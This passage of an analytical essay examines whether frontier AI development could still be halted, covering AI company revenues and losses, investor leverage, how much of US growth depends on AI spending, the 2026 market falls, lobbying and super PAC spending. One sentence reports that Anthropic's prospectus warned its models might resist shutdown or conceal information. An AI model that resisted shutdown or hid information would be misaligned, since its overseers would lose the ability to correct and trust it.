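The example also shows how much investors could achieve by refusing to fund a company. Suppose a model earns *m* times its training cost and its successor would cost *g* times as much to train. Without investors, the company can pay for the successor only if *m* is at least *g*. Otherwise, it can still afford a model that costs *m* times as much as the last one, which with the table's numbers means twice as much instead of five times. Investors can force the company to shrink its training runs only if *m* is below 1. If *m* is between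 1 and *g*, they can slow the company but not halt it. Even if its training budget stayed flat, better algorithms would keep improving its models.

Companies also have to pay for computing power before they earn revenue from it. Amodei said in February 2026 that it takes one to two years to build and reserve a data centre (Fortune, 2026). If Anthropic's revenue kept growing tenfold a year from about $10 billion, it could pass $1 trillion by the time the data centre was ready. A company that ordered computing power on that basis could go bankrupt if growth fell short. Judging whether a model's revenue will cover the cost of its successor therefore depends partly on a forecast of that revenue.

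### What the accounts show

OpenAI is still private and has not published its accounts. The writer Ed Zitron made its audited statement for 2025 public, and the Financial Times verified it, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. Anthropic had to publish its finances in an S-1, the document American law requires before a company sells shares to the public.

| Company and period | Revenue | Operating result | Source |
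|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2025 | $13.1 billion | Loss of $20.9 billion | Audited accounts, leaked |
| OpenAI, March 2026 | $2 billion a month | Not given | Company statement |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.6 billion | Loss of $8.1 billion | Annual accounts in the S-1, which must be audited |
| Anthropic, January to March 2026 | $4.7 billion | Loss of $1.7 billion | Calculated from the S-1 |
| Anthropic, April to June 2026 | $11.6 billion | Profit of $1.0 billion | Company filing |
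| Anthropic, July to September 2026 | $17.0 billion | Loss of $0.6 billion | Company filing |

The operating result is revenue minus the cost of running the business, including research on future models. Both companies also reported far larger net losses, but these are weak evidence of whether they can fund themselves. Anthropic lost $80.7 billion in the first half of 2026, but $72.4 billion of that was a charge on notes that investors can convert into shares, according to Financial Express's *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses*. The notes became more valuable as the company's valuation rose, and accounting rules count that increase as a loss even though no cash left the company. Most of OpenAI's net loss for 2025 had a similar cause.

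Companies often quote a run rate, which is a recent month's or quarter's revenue scaled up to a year. In February 2026 Anthropic gave a run rate of $14 billion, according to Fortune, although its revenue for all of 2025 was a third of that. By May its run rate was $47 billion. Amodei recalled in his podcast interview that Anthropic reached a forecast of $100 million in its first year of sales. He probably meant a run rate, since the S-1 gives revenue of $41 million for 2023.

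Forecasts for OpenAI come from weaker sources. It will reportedly burn through more than $100 billion by 2029, according to Christopher's *What ChatGPT maker OpenAI’s IPO plans mean for the future*. Unnamed sources told Reuters that OpenAI doesn't expect a profit until 2030, according to ITWeb's *OpenAI’s trillion-dollar question*. Both articles date from June, and such forecasts can be too pessimistic. In December 2025, Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* reported that Anthropic was on course to break even in two years, but Anthropic made its first operating profit within seven months.

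OpenAI has raised more than $185 billion from investors since 2015, including $122 billion in a single round in March 2026. It filed confidentially for a stock-market listing in June, then postponed it to 2027. Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November, raising $81.3 billion in the largest initial public offering on record. It also raised $26 billion by selling shares privately to AMD, Broadcom, Alphabet, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026).

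### Where the two companies stand

Anthropic and OpenAI both cover their serving costs. Anthropic spent $2.4 billion on serving customers in the first half of 2026, against revenue of $16.3 billion, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. That left 85 cents of each dollar of revenue, up from 12 cents a year earlier. After marketing and fees to partners who resell Claude, it kept about 66 cents. OpenAI's margin is thinner, with $7.5 billion in direct costs against revenue of $13.1 billion in 2025.

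It is harder to tell whether a model earns back the cost of its training, because neither company publishes accounts for individual models. Amodei told Collison that the business looks very viable when each model is considered separately, but declined to make specific claims. A rough test is to compare what a company earned in one period with what it spent in the previous period, when it was building the models it later sold.

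For Anthropic, 66% of first-half revenue is about $10.7 billion. That is nearly as much as its total operating costs for 2025, which were about $11.1 billion excluding a $1.5 billion legal settlement. The models on sale have therefore very probably earned back the cost of training them.

OpenAI does worse on the same test. After direct costs, it had about $5.6 billion left from its 2025 revenue. It had spent $7.8 billion on research in 2024, according to 赵 in *OpenAI去年烧钱340亿美元，预计净亏损385亿，亏损额同比扩大近8倍*, and it spent $5.7 billion on sales and marketing in 2025. Some of that research may bring in revenue later. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, also thinks OpenAI did better than Anthropic in the third quarter of 2026, so this may have changed.

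Only Anthropic has come close to funding the training of its next models with revenue from its current ones. Its costs include current research, so its operating profit in the second quarter meant that customers were also paying for the next models. The third-quarter loss included a $2 billion non-cash charge for a donation-matching programme, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss*. Without that charge, Anthropic would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion, even though it had bought $5 billion of expensive short-term computing power to meet excess demand.

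Anthropic is therefore roughly at this threshold at its current level of spending, but it has ordered far more computing power. Its purchase and lease commitments total $895.4 billion, nearly all for computing. About $69.8 billion is due within 12 months of September, slightly more than a year's revenue at the third-quarter pace ($67.8 billion). Revenue will probably be higher by then, since it grew 47% in that quarter. Jay Goldberg, an analyst at Seaport Research Partners, thinks Anthropic could be profitable for one or two more quarters and then start losing money again.

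A company can also stop depending on its investors by raising their money early. Mowshowitz calculates that Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion of it. With the proceeds of the listing and the private sale, it would have about $237 billion, not counting any spending since September. That would cover its commitments for more than three years at the rate due over the next 12 months, without any new investment. In practice, investors had lost their leverage over Anthropic by late November, whether or not its revenue covers the next model.

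### Rich parents and poor start-ups

Google and Meta pay for their models mainly out of advertising profits, so their AI work can lose money for years without any outside investor deciding whether to fund the next model. If a halt became unachievable once investors could no longer withhold that funding, it would have been unachievable for Google before anyone built a frontier model.

An AI developer with a rich parent company can still need outside money. In October 2026 Meta was aiming to raise up to $95 billion in its largest share sale ever, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing shows explosive growth, risks and staggering costs* (2026). SpaceX, which owns the company that makes the Grok models, lost $4.9 billion in 2025 and raised $85.7 billion from its listing in June.

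Chinese start-ups are among the companies least able to pay for their own training. According to 80,000 Hours, China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do, partly because most Chinese developers publish their best models for free. The start-ups among them need new releases to raise money, so depending on investors gives them a reason to go faster.

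### Have investors ever used the lever for safety?

There is no well-documented case of investors refusing to fund a leading AI company until it slowed down or made its models safer. Some have declined to invest for other reasons. Amodei recalled that when he forecast $100 million of revenue in 2023, several investors told him he had lost all credibility. In October 2026, some investors cut their valuation of Anthropic from about $2 trillion to $1.5 trillion after it disclosed more of its finances.

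Anthropic's listing was a good test of whether warnings deter investors. Risk factors took up about 80 of the 261 pages in the main body of the prospectus, according to Business Today's *Anthropic IPO*, and Anthropic wrote that its models might resist shutdown or conceal information. Two months earlier, Amodei had called for the industry to slow down. Investors still paid $83 a share, more than the $70 to $78 Anthropic had asked for, and the shares opened at $111.50.

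Some of the largest investors in AI companies also profit from what those companies spend, which gives them little reason to make the companies train less. Microsoft, an early backer of OpenAI, received about $17.2 billion of the $34 billion that OpenAI spent in 2025. Amazon and Google own stakes in Anthropic, sell it computing power, resell Claude and compete with it, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books*. The six buyers in Anthropic's private sale all make AI chips or rent out computing power.

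Investors could still slow AI development by accident. If they lost confidence in the returns, OpenAI would probably have to cut its training budget, however safe its models were. Self-funding would protect a company from such a slump in investment. But people who want a halt couldn't choose when a slump began, and nothing would stop development from resuming after it ended.

Financial pressure can also reach a self-funding company through its suppliers. Anthropic warned in its amended filing that it might not get all the computing power it has ordered if its partners can't raise the money to buy chips, according to The Standard's *Anthropic's loss shrinks, revenue jumps ahead of blockbuster IPO*. One of its largest deals, worth up to $120.5 billion, is with SpaceX's AI unit, and either side can cancel it on 90 days' notice from early 2027. Customers can also apply pressure, since two of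 them provided nearly a quarter of Anthropic's revenue in 2025 and many large clients have no long-term contract. Customers could leave quickly over safety concerns, but they could also leave during a pause to get a better model elsewhere.

### What a stock-market listing changes

A Nasdaq listing would not give public shareholders enough votes to make Anthropic slow down. The seven co-founders jointly hold a special share with 50.1% of the votes, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to protect the company's mission, elects four of the seven directors.

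The same structure protects the company if shareholders want it to go faster. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' interests against its mission of developing AI responsibly. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggests that this could lead some investors to value the shares less. A lower share price would make it more expensive to raise money by selling more shares, but the company has plenty of money for now.

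The main change is that outsiders learn more. Before the S-1, nobody outside the company could check what share of its computing went to research, a figure that matters for any scheme to cap it. The amended filing also revealed that Anthropic was considering changes to its safety rules that would require people to review decisions in some of its research and development. Regulators and courts can use these disclosures, even if shareholders don't.

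### Could profits pay for a pause?

A company that stops training may run out of money before it can start again, unless its existing models earn enough to support it. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* reports that, in a message after Anthropic's IPO, Amodei promised to take "as long as is necessary" to be confident that new systems are safe, and not to bend to business or political pressure. He said that the company's improved finances strengthened its resolve.

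In the short run, a pause might raise Anthropic's profits. Tom's Hardware estimates that at least $5.9 billion of the company's $8.9 billion computing bill in the first half of 2026 went on training, research and internal use. Anthropic treats its computing power as one shared pool and has had more demand than it could serve. If it stopped training, it could use many of the same chips for paying customers and buy less short-term capacity. Larsen and Dean propose much the same shift from research to customers.

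The long-term contracts are a bigger problem, because Anthropic owes Google and Amazon minimum payments whether or not it uses the computing power. About $447.5 billion of its total commitments falls due before the end of 2030. If a halt froze revenue at the third-quarter pace, Anthropic would take in about $288 billion over that period. It could cover the difference from its $237 billion in cash, but that would leave only about $78 billion for more than four years of salaries, partner fees and all other expenses, with another $448 billion of commitments due later. Revenue might well keep growing during a halt, however. Amodei told Collison that large companies were using only a fraction of what existing models could do, and that the market would be huge even if the models stopped improving.

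How a pause affects a company's prices also depends on whether its rivals stop. In *AI Models as Standalone P&Ls*, Dubach points out that if leading companies stop spending on new models, open-source alternatives will catch up and offer the same capabilities for much less. Open-source models lag by four to seven months, so a company that paused alone could lose its ability to charge high prices within a year. A worldwide halt would remove the threat of better models, though cheaper copies of today's models could still push prices down.

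Anthropic's filing is more cautious than Amodei's message. Mowshowitz reads it as saying that the company will accept outside evaluators on its own but will pace development only if the whole industry does. He also takes it to mean that Anthropic's business will lose to its rivals unless it automates its own research. Profits let a company afford a pause for a while, but it still has a competitive reason to avoid one.

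### Self-funded companies and the law

Governments can still stop a company that no longer needs investors. In June 2026, Anthropic was in its first profitable quarter and ended the month with more than $131 billion in cash and short-term investments. It still disabled two of its models worldwide after the Commerce Department told the company it needed an export licence. Tencent and Alibaba have large profitable businesses, but American chip rules are slowing their training.

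Courts can also order a company to stop. *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* (Moran, 2026) reports that a coalition of advocacy groups is suing Anthropic and other developers, alleging that they knowingly built models capable of causing catastrophic harm. A rich company can afford better lawyers and a longer fight, but it would have to obey such an order.

A government could also forbid funds and banks to finance frontier training, but this would not stop a company that can pay for its own. Losing this option would matter little, because a government willing to ban the financing could ban the training directly, and the chips used for training are easier to find than the money that funds it.

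## The weight of AI investment in the US economy

A government that could ban frontier training might still refuse to, because a ban would hurt people's savings and jobs. Supporters of this proposed marker argue that so much growth, stock-market wealth and debt now depends on continued AI progress that no government would accept the losses from a halt.

Some campaigners for a halt say that stopping in 2023 would have cost venture capitalists tens of billions of dollars. By early 2026, seven technology companies (Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and Tesla) made up 34% of the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, and much of the public owned their shares through pensions and index funds. The campaigners think a halt now would probably cause a recession, but a survivable one. They expect a halt to become politically impossible within a few years, however great the danger.

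Politicians already cite AI investment as a reason not to regulate. According to Mugglehead, President Trump argued in November 2025 that AI investment made the US economy the "hottest" in the world and warned that a patchwork of state rules could slow it. Trump was opposing ordinary regulation, however, and someone who believed that AI might cause a catastrophe would weigh the investment differently.

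### From $315 billion to a share of growth

Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft spent about $410 billion on capital expenditure in 2025 and planned to spend about $725 billion in 2026, according to Financial Times figures that Tom's Hardware reported after the first quarter. ColoradoBiz puts yearly US GDP at $31 trillion, so the $315 billion increase equals about 1% of GDP and the full $725 billion about 2.3%.

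The increase adds much less than 1% to GDP, because GDP counts only what people produce in the United States. Hannah Rubinton, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, gave ColoradoBiz the example of a shop that buys a Chinese sofa for $500 and sells it for $1,000. GDP mostly records the $500 difference. Likewise, when a company installs a $1 million server from Taiwan, statisticians add $1 million to investment and subtract $1 million for the import. Most AI hardware is imported. *Technology Shocks, the AI Boom, and the U.S. Current Account* (Fiori, Lipa and Nuenninghoff, 2026) found that about 90% of high-technology equipment comes from abroad, mainly East Asia.

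The four companies also build data centres in other countries, and that spending doesn't count towards American GDP. If a quarter of the extra $315 billion goes abroad, $236 billion is spent in the US. If two-thirds of that buys computing equipment and 90% of the equipment is imported, another $142 billion doesn't count. About $95 billion remains, or 0.3% of GDP. If equipment is only a third of the domestic spending, about $165 billion remains, or 0.5%. The foreign and equipment shares are assumptions to show the size of the correction.

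Some of the spending has little to do with AI. Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026) report in *The AI Buildout and the Economy* that servers and networking equipment made up only about a third of Amazon's property and equipment at the end of 2025, since Amazon also builds warehouses. Higher prices also absorb some of the money. Prices for computers and related equipment rose at an annual rate of 13.1% in the third quarter of 2026, according to The National Memo's *Third-Quarter Growth Driven By AI Bubble Still Leaves Economy Vulnerable*, and economic growth excludes price rises. But the total for the four companies omits spending by other AI firms, and Soto and colleagues note that the big companies increasingly lease data centres, which may not appear in their capital expenditure.

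### What economists have measured

Soto and colleagues at the Federal Reserve Board add up the contributions of software, data centres, power facilities and computers to GDP growth, then adjust for net imports of computers and parts. Their results vary a lot from quarter to quarter, according to Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026). In the last quarter of 2025, AI-related spending added 0.75 percentage points to annualised growth before the import adjustment and 0.14 points after it. In the first quarter of 2026, it added 0.73 points after the adjustment, which subtracted 0.45 points.

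Other economists have produced very different figures, mostly because they treat imports differently.

| Period | What the economist counted | Result | Economist |
|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | Investment in information processing equipment and software | 92% of growth | Jason Furman, Harvard |
| Third quarter of 2025 | AI-related investment | 39% of growth | St. Louis Fed economists |
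| 2025 | AI investment | "Basically zero" contribution | Jan Hatzius, Goldman Sachs |
| Year to the second quarter of 2026 | All information processing, software and data centres, without subtracting imports | 50.2% of growth | James Knightley, ING |
| Third quarter of 2026 | Computers and software, compared with imports of computers and chips | The two roughly cancel out | Menzie Chinn |

Gizmodo reports the first three estimates. Knightley (2026) also used a narrower definition that included only computers, peripherals and software, which still came to 44% before he subtracted imports. Chinn's calculation, in Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026), leaves out data centre and power station construction, which creates more work for Americans than buying servers does.

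Shares of growth can also be misleading when growth is low. A chart in *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (Brown, 2026) shows the economy growing at a rate of 0.2% in the last quarter of 2025. On the Federal Reserve economists' figures, AI accounted for about 70% of that (0.14 / 0.2). In the next quarter the economy grew by 2.1%, and AI's share fell to about 35% (0.73 / 2.1), even though its contribution was about five times as large.

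The third quarter of 2026 is the best recent test of whether US growth depends mostly on AI investment. The economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3%, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). Boston 25 News' *US economy grows at brisk 3.4% pace in third quarter* (2026) reports that investment in information processing equipment rose at a rate of 37.4% in the first estimate. But Chinn calculates that, after allowing for imports, little of the 4.3% came directly from computers and software, which suggests that most of the growth did not depend on AI investment.

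Another problem with using growth to measure dependence is that spending adds to growth only while it rises. The four companies would have to spend about $1.04 trillion in 2027 to make the same dollar contribution as in 2026. If they spent the same amount as in 2026, their contribution to growth would fall to zero even without a government halt.

### Shares and household wealth

The bigger exposure may be through the stock market. When share prices rise, people who own shares feel richer and spend more. In Econbrowser's *“Core GDP” and AI Related Imports and Investment Contribution to GDP* (August 2026), Chinn estimated that if real household wealth ended the year no higher than it began, consumption growth would fall by about one percentage point and GDP growth by about two-thirds of a point. For wealth to end the year flat, the S&P 500 would have to fall about 7% between June and December.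 The reduction in GDP growth would be nearly as large as the amount AI investment added in its strong first quarter.

The National Memo's commentary on the third-quarter figures describes the same dependence. Total wages after inflation had risen only 0.6% over the year, but consumption was growing at an annual rate of 3.8%. The commentary attributes the gap to people saving less and richer households spending some of their stock market gains. This is plausible, though the national totals don't show which households spent the money.

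The 34% figure overstates how much of the index depends on AI. Apple mostly sells phones, Amazon sells goods, and Alphabet and Meta earn most of their revenue from advertising. A halt would lower how much investors value these companies' future AI profits, but would leave their existing businesses in place. It might even help some of them. Alphabet's advertising business faces competition from chatbots, and a halt would at least stop the chatbots from improving.

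### Borrowed money

Debt could make a fall in AI spending more dangerous, because a borrower still owes the money after its data centres lose value. Shareholders can lose half their investment without anyone going bankrupt, but if a company can't repay a loan, its lenders lose money too and may lend less to other borrowers.

The largest companies used to have ample cash for their building programmes, but Alphabet no longer does. In the third quarter of 2026 its capital expenditure was $51.4 billion and it spent $9.1 billion more than it took in, according to International Business Times' *Alphabet Stock Plunges 13% in Worst Day Since IPO* (2026). Its long-term debt rose from $21.6 billion to $125.1 billion in a year, according to the Israeli news site ynet. Alphabet can afford this debt, which equals little more than a year's profit at the third-quarter rate.

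Smaller firms are in a weaker position. By late November the yield on 2031 bonds from CoreWeave, which buys AI chips and rents out access to them, was almost 18%, according to CNA's *AI stock rout deepens, with Anthropic hitting $74* (2026). Investors demand a yield that high only when they see a serious risk of default. The cost of insuring the debt of Oracle, Alphabet, SpaceX and CoreWeave against default also reached record highs.

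If a halt reduced demand for computing power, firms like CoreWeave would probably fail first. Whether their failure would damage the wider economy depends on who lent to them and how much those lenders had themselves borrowed. Governments would need this information before a halt, and would have good reason to collect it even without one.

### The market falls of autumn 2026

The Nasdaq-100, an index dominated by technology companies, set a record of about 31,361 points in early October 2026. By 25 November it had briefly fallen 20% below that record. It closed that day about 17% below the record, according to The Business Times' *Nasdaq-100 slides into correction as AI doubts and inflation collide* (2026). CNA reports that an index of chip companies had fallen more than 43% since June.

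On 29 October Alphabet's shares had their worst day since the company listed in 2004. International Business Times puts the fall at about 13%, or $496 billion, while Marketplace's *Here's why Alphabet stock plummeted today* (2026) gives 12%. Profits had missed forecasts, mainly because Alphabet's stake in SpaceX lost value. Search advertising had grown more slowly than analysts expected, and investors worried about the cost of data centres. Fortune's *Alphabet's stock has worst day in over 20 years* (2026) reports that four out of five companies in the S&P 500 still rose that day. A columnist at TechCentral.ie pointed out that the fall only returned the share price to its level from earlier in the year.

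The fall on 5 November is more relevant to a halt, because investors feared that the Democrats, who had just won the midterm elections, would slow the construction of data centres. UBS estimated that construction pauses could put at risk about 30% of the American capacity due in 2028. Nvidia fell 9% and AMD 15% during the day, and the Nasdaq-100 was on course to lose more than $2 trillion, according to The Korea Times' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day* (2026). Higher interest rates, which make it harder for smaller firms to borrow, added to the selling.

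Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned in November amid the smuggling scandal, though the company later reinstated him. By 20 November Nvidia's shares had fallen more than 30% since the story broke, despite good quarterly results, according to Gupta in *Nvidia stock crash*. The S&P 500 lost 3.7% that day, leaving it more than 10% below its October high. On 4 December Nvidia was down another 8.1% with an hour of trading left, according to Newsday's *Drops for Nvidia and other AI stocks erase Wall Street's gain* (2026). The Wall Street Journal had reported that OpenAI was behind its revenue targets, and investors doubted that AI would earn enough to justify its cost. The S&P 500 closed 1.4% lower at 7,301.65, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *S&P 500 Closes Down 1.4% as Nasdaq Leads a Broad Tech Retreat* (2026).

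None of these reports cites a slowdown in AI progress as a cause. Investors were worrying about debt, interest rates, tariffs, inflation and returns. On the day Nvidia fell 9%, METR published its finding that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. So continued progress isn't enough to support AI share prices, although a halt could still push them much lower.

The effect on the wider economy will take longer to see. Real consumer spending stalled in October, and employers cut a net 6,000 jobs in November, when economists had expected a gain of 90,000. Brown reports that the saving rate rose in October, which may be a sign that people had begun to feel poorer. But the stock market set its record that same month, and high inflation could explain the stall in spending just as well.

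### What a halt would take away

Companies could keep selling their existing models under a halt on training, so demand for computing power wouldn't disappear. Rubinton and Patro (2026), in *Tracking AI's Contribution to GDP Growth*, expect wider adoption and new uses to require substantial investment in hardware, software and data centres. Some of the data centres now under construction would therefore have customers even if no one trained a better model.

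A halt would lead companies to cancel some of their AI investment, because they planned it for models that the halt would forbid. Suppose the four largest companies cancelled half of their planned $725 billion. On the assumptions used earlier, between 30% and 52% of that money counts towards American GDP, so the direct loss would be 0.4% to 0.6% of GDP. If they cancelled all of it, the loss would be 0.7% to 1.2%. Builders and electricians who lost their jobs would spend less, and falling share prices would reduce consumption further. Together these effects could plausibly cause a recession, especially if lenders failed.

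The economy would recover part of the loss, because the AI boom has drawn resources away from other uses. The National Memo reports that businesses in some parts of the country can't find construction workers, and that investment in buildings other than data centres has fallen since the start of 2025. Housing investment has declined in six of the last seven quarters amid high mortgage rates. With less AI spending, builders could find workers more easily, and the Federal Reserve would have less reason to keep rates high. But this adjustment would take months or years, and a recession could come first.

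These estimates support the campaigners' view that the economic cost of a pause has grown since 2023, but not the stronger prediction that one would bring a lasting collapse.

### Would a government accept the losses?

In the autumn of 2026, the American authorities did several things that hurt AI companies' shares. During the November rout, the Trump administration proposed new tariffs on imports from 14 trading partners, just after tightening the rules on Chinese access to chips. In early December, after two months of falling technology shares, investors still widely expected the Federal Reserve to raise interest rates at its next meeting, because inflation was 3.8%. Voters had meanwhile elected a Congress that investors expected to slow the building of data centres, though many other issues also influenced the vote.

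So governments do accept losses in AI shares for the sake of other goals. In 2020 many went much further and closed large parts of their economies to slow a pandemic. But they could see people dying, and most expected to reopen within months. A halt would cause immediate economic losses to prevent a harm that might never have come, and everyone would know which government was responsible. This is the best argument for the marker. It also means that the threshold depends on how seriously a government takes the danger, which capital expenditure and share prices don't measure.

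A crash from another cause would lower the economic barrier to a halt, because investors would have less wealth left to lose and fewer companies would be planning data centres. Such a crash can happen quickly: in autumn 2026, the Nasdaq-100 lost a fifth of its value in only seven weeks. But a government in a recession may be desperate for growth and tempted to rescue AI companies instead of restricting them. Share prices can also recover. Because the economy's exposure to AI investment rises and falls with the market, it is a poor marker of a point of no return.

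The American figures also leave out a large part of the cost, because they subtract imports, and that share of the loss would fall on the countries that make the equipment. Fiori and colleagues studied earlier technology booms and found that American investment had raised output in Taiwan and South Korea by more than their total trade with the United States would suggest. A fall in American investment would presumably reduce their output by more than trade would suggest, too. Taiwan makes most of the advanced chips, and South Korean firms dominate the market for high-bandwidth memory, so a halt enforced through chips would need cooperation from governments whose economies might lose more, relative to their size, than the American economy would. The proposal to switch factories to inference-only chips would cost these countries less, since the factories would still have something to sell.

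## Public dependence on AI and the political influence of AI companies

Voters might resist a halt even if it cost them no money, because they rely on AI in their lives and work. AI companies might also grow powerful enough to block restrictions that voters want. Barnett treats these pathways separately, but thinks company influence would worsen the effects of dependence. A company with hundreds of millions of users can tell them that a proposed law threatens something they use every day.

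### Relying on a model and relying on a better one

A hospital might use a model to write up doctors' notes and let its typists go. If the government then switched the model off, the hospital would have to hire and train new typists, and its records would suffer in the meantime. If the government only stopped companies from building a better model, the hospital could keep using the one it had. That model would gradually go out of date, since training data from 2026 wouldn't include a drug approved in 2029. But staff could add the new drug's documentation to the model's input, and MIRI's draft allows a limited amount of further training.

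Alfour's "soft" point of no return could pass without making it harder to halt AI development, unless people also depended on AI continuing to improve. A patient who hopes AI will find a cure has a reason to want better models, and Barnett expects companies to promise such benefits before they exist. But the patient would have the same hope without ever having used a chatbot, so this kind of support doesn't necessarily grow as more people use AI.

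### How many people and firms use AI

OpenAI said in October 2025 that ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users, about a tenth of the world's population. That total includes both people who asked for one recipe and people who use it all day at work, so it is a poor measure of how many people would struggle without ChatGPT.

In a regular US Census Bureau survey, the share of businesses that reported using AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, according to figures in the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* and Alex Tabarrok's *AI and Employment* (both 2026). The survey counts firms rather than workers, and most firms are small, so it may understate how many people work somewhere that uses AI. But a firm that uses AI may be able to stop without much trouble.

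Both figures show that AI is spreading quickly, but they don't measure dependence. Measuring dependence would require knowing what people could use instead and how long switching would take.

### The return and retirement of GPT-4o

When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Many users protested, including some who had come to treat GPT-4o as a companion, and within days OpenAI restored it for paying subscribers. In February 2026 OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT again, saying that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day.

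That percentage probably understates users' attachment to GPT-4o, because people on the free plan couldn't choose it. Even so, 0.1% of 800 million users would be 800,000 people.

The protest is evidence that a fairly small group can make a company reverse a decision within days, which should worry anyone planning to shut down existing models. But it is poor evidence that users would resist a halt on development, because the protesters had just been given a newer model and wanted the old one back. A halt that left existing models running would give companies less reason to retire the ones people liked. The second withdrawal suggests that this kind of attachment can also fade or be overridden, although users still had other models to turn to.

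### Lobbying over chips

AI companies have already influenced the chip controls that a halt would rely on. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), the Trump administration agreed in December 2025 to let Nvidia sell H200 chips to approved Chinese customers, after months of lobbying by the company's chief executive, Jensen Huang. By 11 May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers.

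None of those chips had shipped by then, and Nvidia later said it had halted H200 shipments to China. In November the department restricted Chinese companies' access to rented chips and put Megaspeed, the Nvidia customer accused of smuggling, on its trade blacklist. House leaders of both parties supported adding more chip restrictions to the annual defence bill. Within a year, Nvidia had won a major concession and lost most of the benefit. But the company still had access to the president. Lau and colleagues report that Trump personally lobbied Nvidia's board to reinstate Huang, who had resigned.

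### Leading the Future and the 2026 elections

Two networks of super PACs, which can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections, fought over AI policy in the November 2026 midterms. Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws. Its largest donors include the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Public First wants stronger safeguards and gets significant funding from Anthropic. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* gives their totals.

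| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Congressional candidates backed | 48 | 17 |
| Candidates who won | 41 (two races still uncalled) | 10 |

The 85% win rate of the super PAC Leading the Future is weak evidence of its influence, because it mostly backed candidates who were going to win anyway. It spent about $10 million on the general election, mainly in safe seats (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). In South Carolina, which Trump had carried by 18 points in 2024, it and a linked group spent $4.8 million on the Republican Senate candidate, Darline Graham. Her opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won by 51.1% to 46.7% (Sataua, 2026, *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared*).

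The network put more of its money into primaries, where voters know less about the candidates. White, in *Election results*, looked at 88 seats where AI or crypto groups had spent money on primaries and found that the groups got the result they wanted in 80. Some of those races were easy to win, however, and some of the success was due to the crypto industry.

The most expensive race was the Democratic primary for a House seat in Manhattan. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a co-author of New York's AI safety law, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost, but Stan notes that the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety. The industry had removed a prominent critic without gaining an obvious ally. The spending may still have frightened other politicians, but election results don't measure that.

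The attack on Bores also drew objections from OpenAI employees, after which Brockman dropped a planned second donation of $25 million, according to NDTV Profit. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on ads for Byron Donalds, who was elected governor of Florida, but he then supported state AI rules that its donors opposed. In October, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said AI money in politics was clearly not working.

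Anger at AI does not explain all of this. The Straits Times' *US midterms* notes that the president's party usually loses midterms, and that voters were angry about the cost of living and the war in Iran. Most of the Republicans backed by the pro-safety network also lost.

The companies could also spend far more. The two networks' combined $117 million is less than 1% of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026. Because Public First wants safeguards rather than a halt, the election didn't show what would happen if the whole industry campaigned against a halt.

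### What voters want

Public opinion has moved against the industry. Two-thirds of Americans think AI is moving too fast, according to 80,000 Hours. In NBC's exit poll, two-thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) cites an exit poll in which 56% called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. Voters also approved 40 of 41 ballot measures to limit data centres, by Stan's count.

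These numbers are hard to reconcile with a public that can't bear to see AI restricted. Heavy use and strong distrust evidently coexist.

Opposition to data centres is a weaker sign of support for a halt than it looks. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) found that majorities, including among Republicans, opposed having one built nearby, but the network's earlier polling had linked this scepticism to effects on the environment and local resources. A voter worried about water supplies might be satisfied if the company built elsewhere. CBS News also didn't ask people whether they would accept a recession, or inspections by a foreign government, in return for slower AI.

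### Laws and proposed laws

The industry has had mixed results on state AI laws. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, opposed a broad AI bill in Connecticut and then asked the governor to veto it, but he signed it (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026). In Colorado, Elon Musk's company xAI and the US Justice Department sued over the state's 2024 AI law, and the governor signed a weaker replacement in May 2026, before any court had ruled (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026).

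The industry has also failed to get Congress to override state laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation. President Trump then ordered a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. At one panel, a Republican state legislator from Utah objected even to a three-year federal override, because "three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

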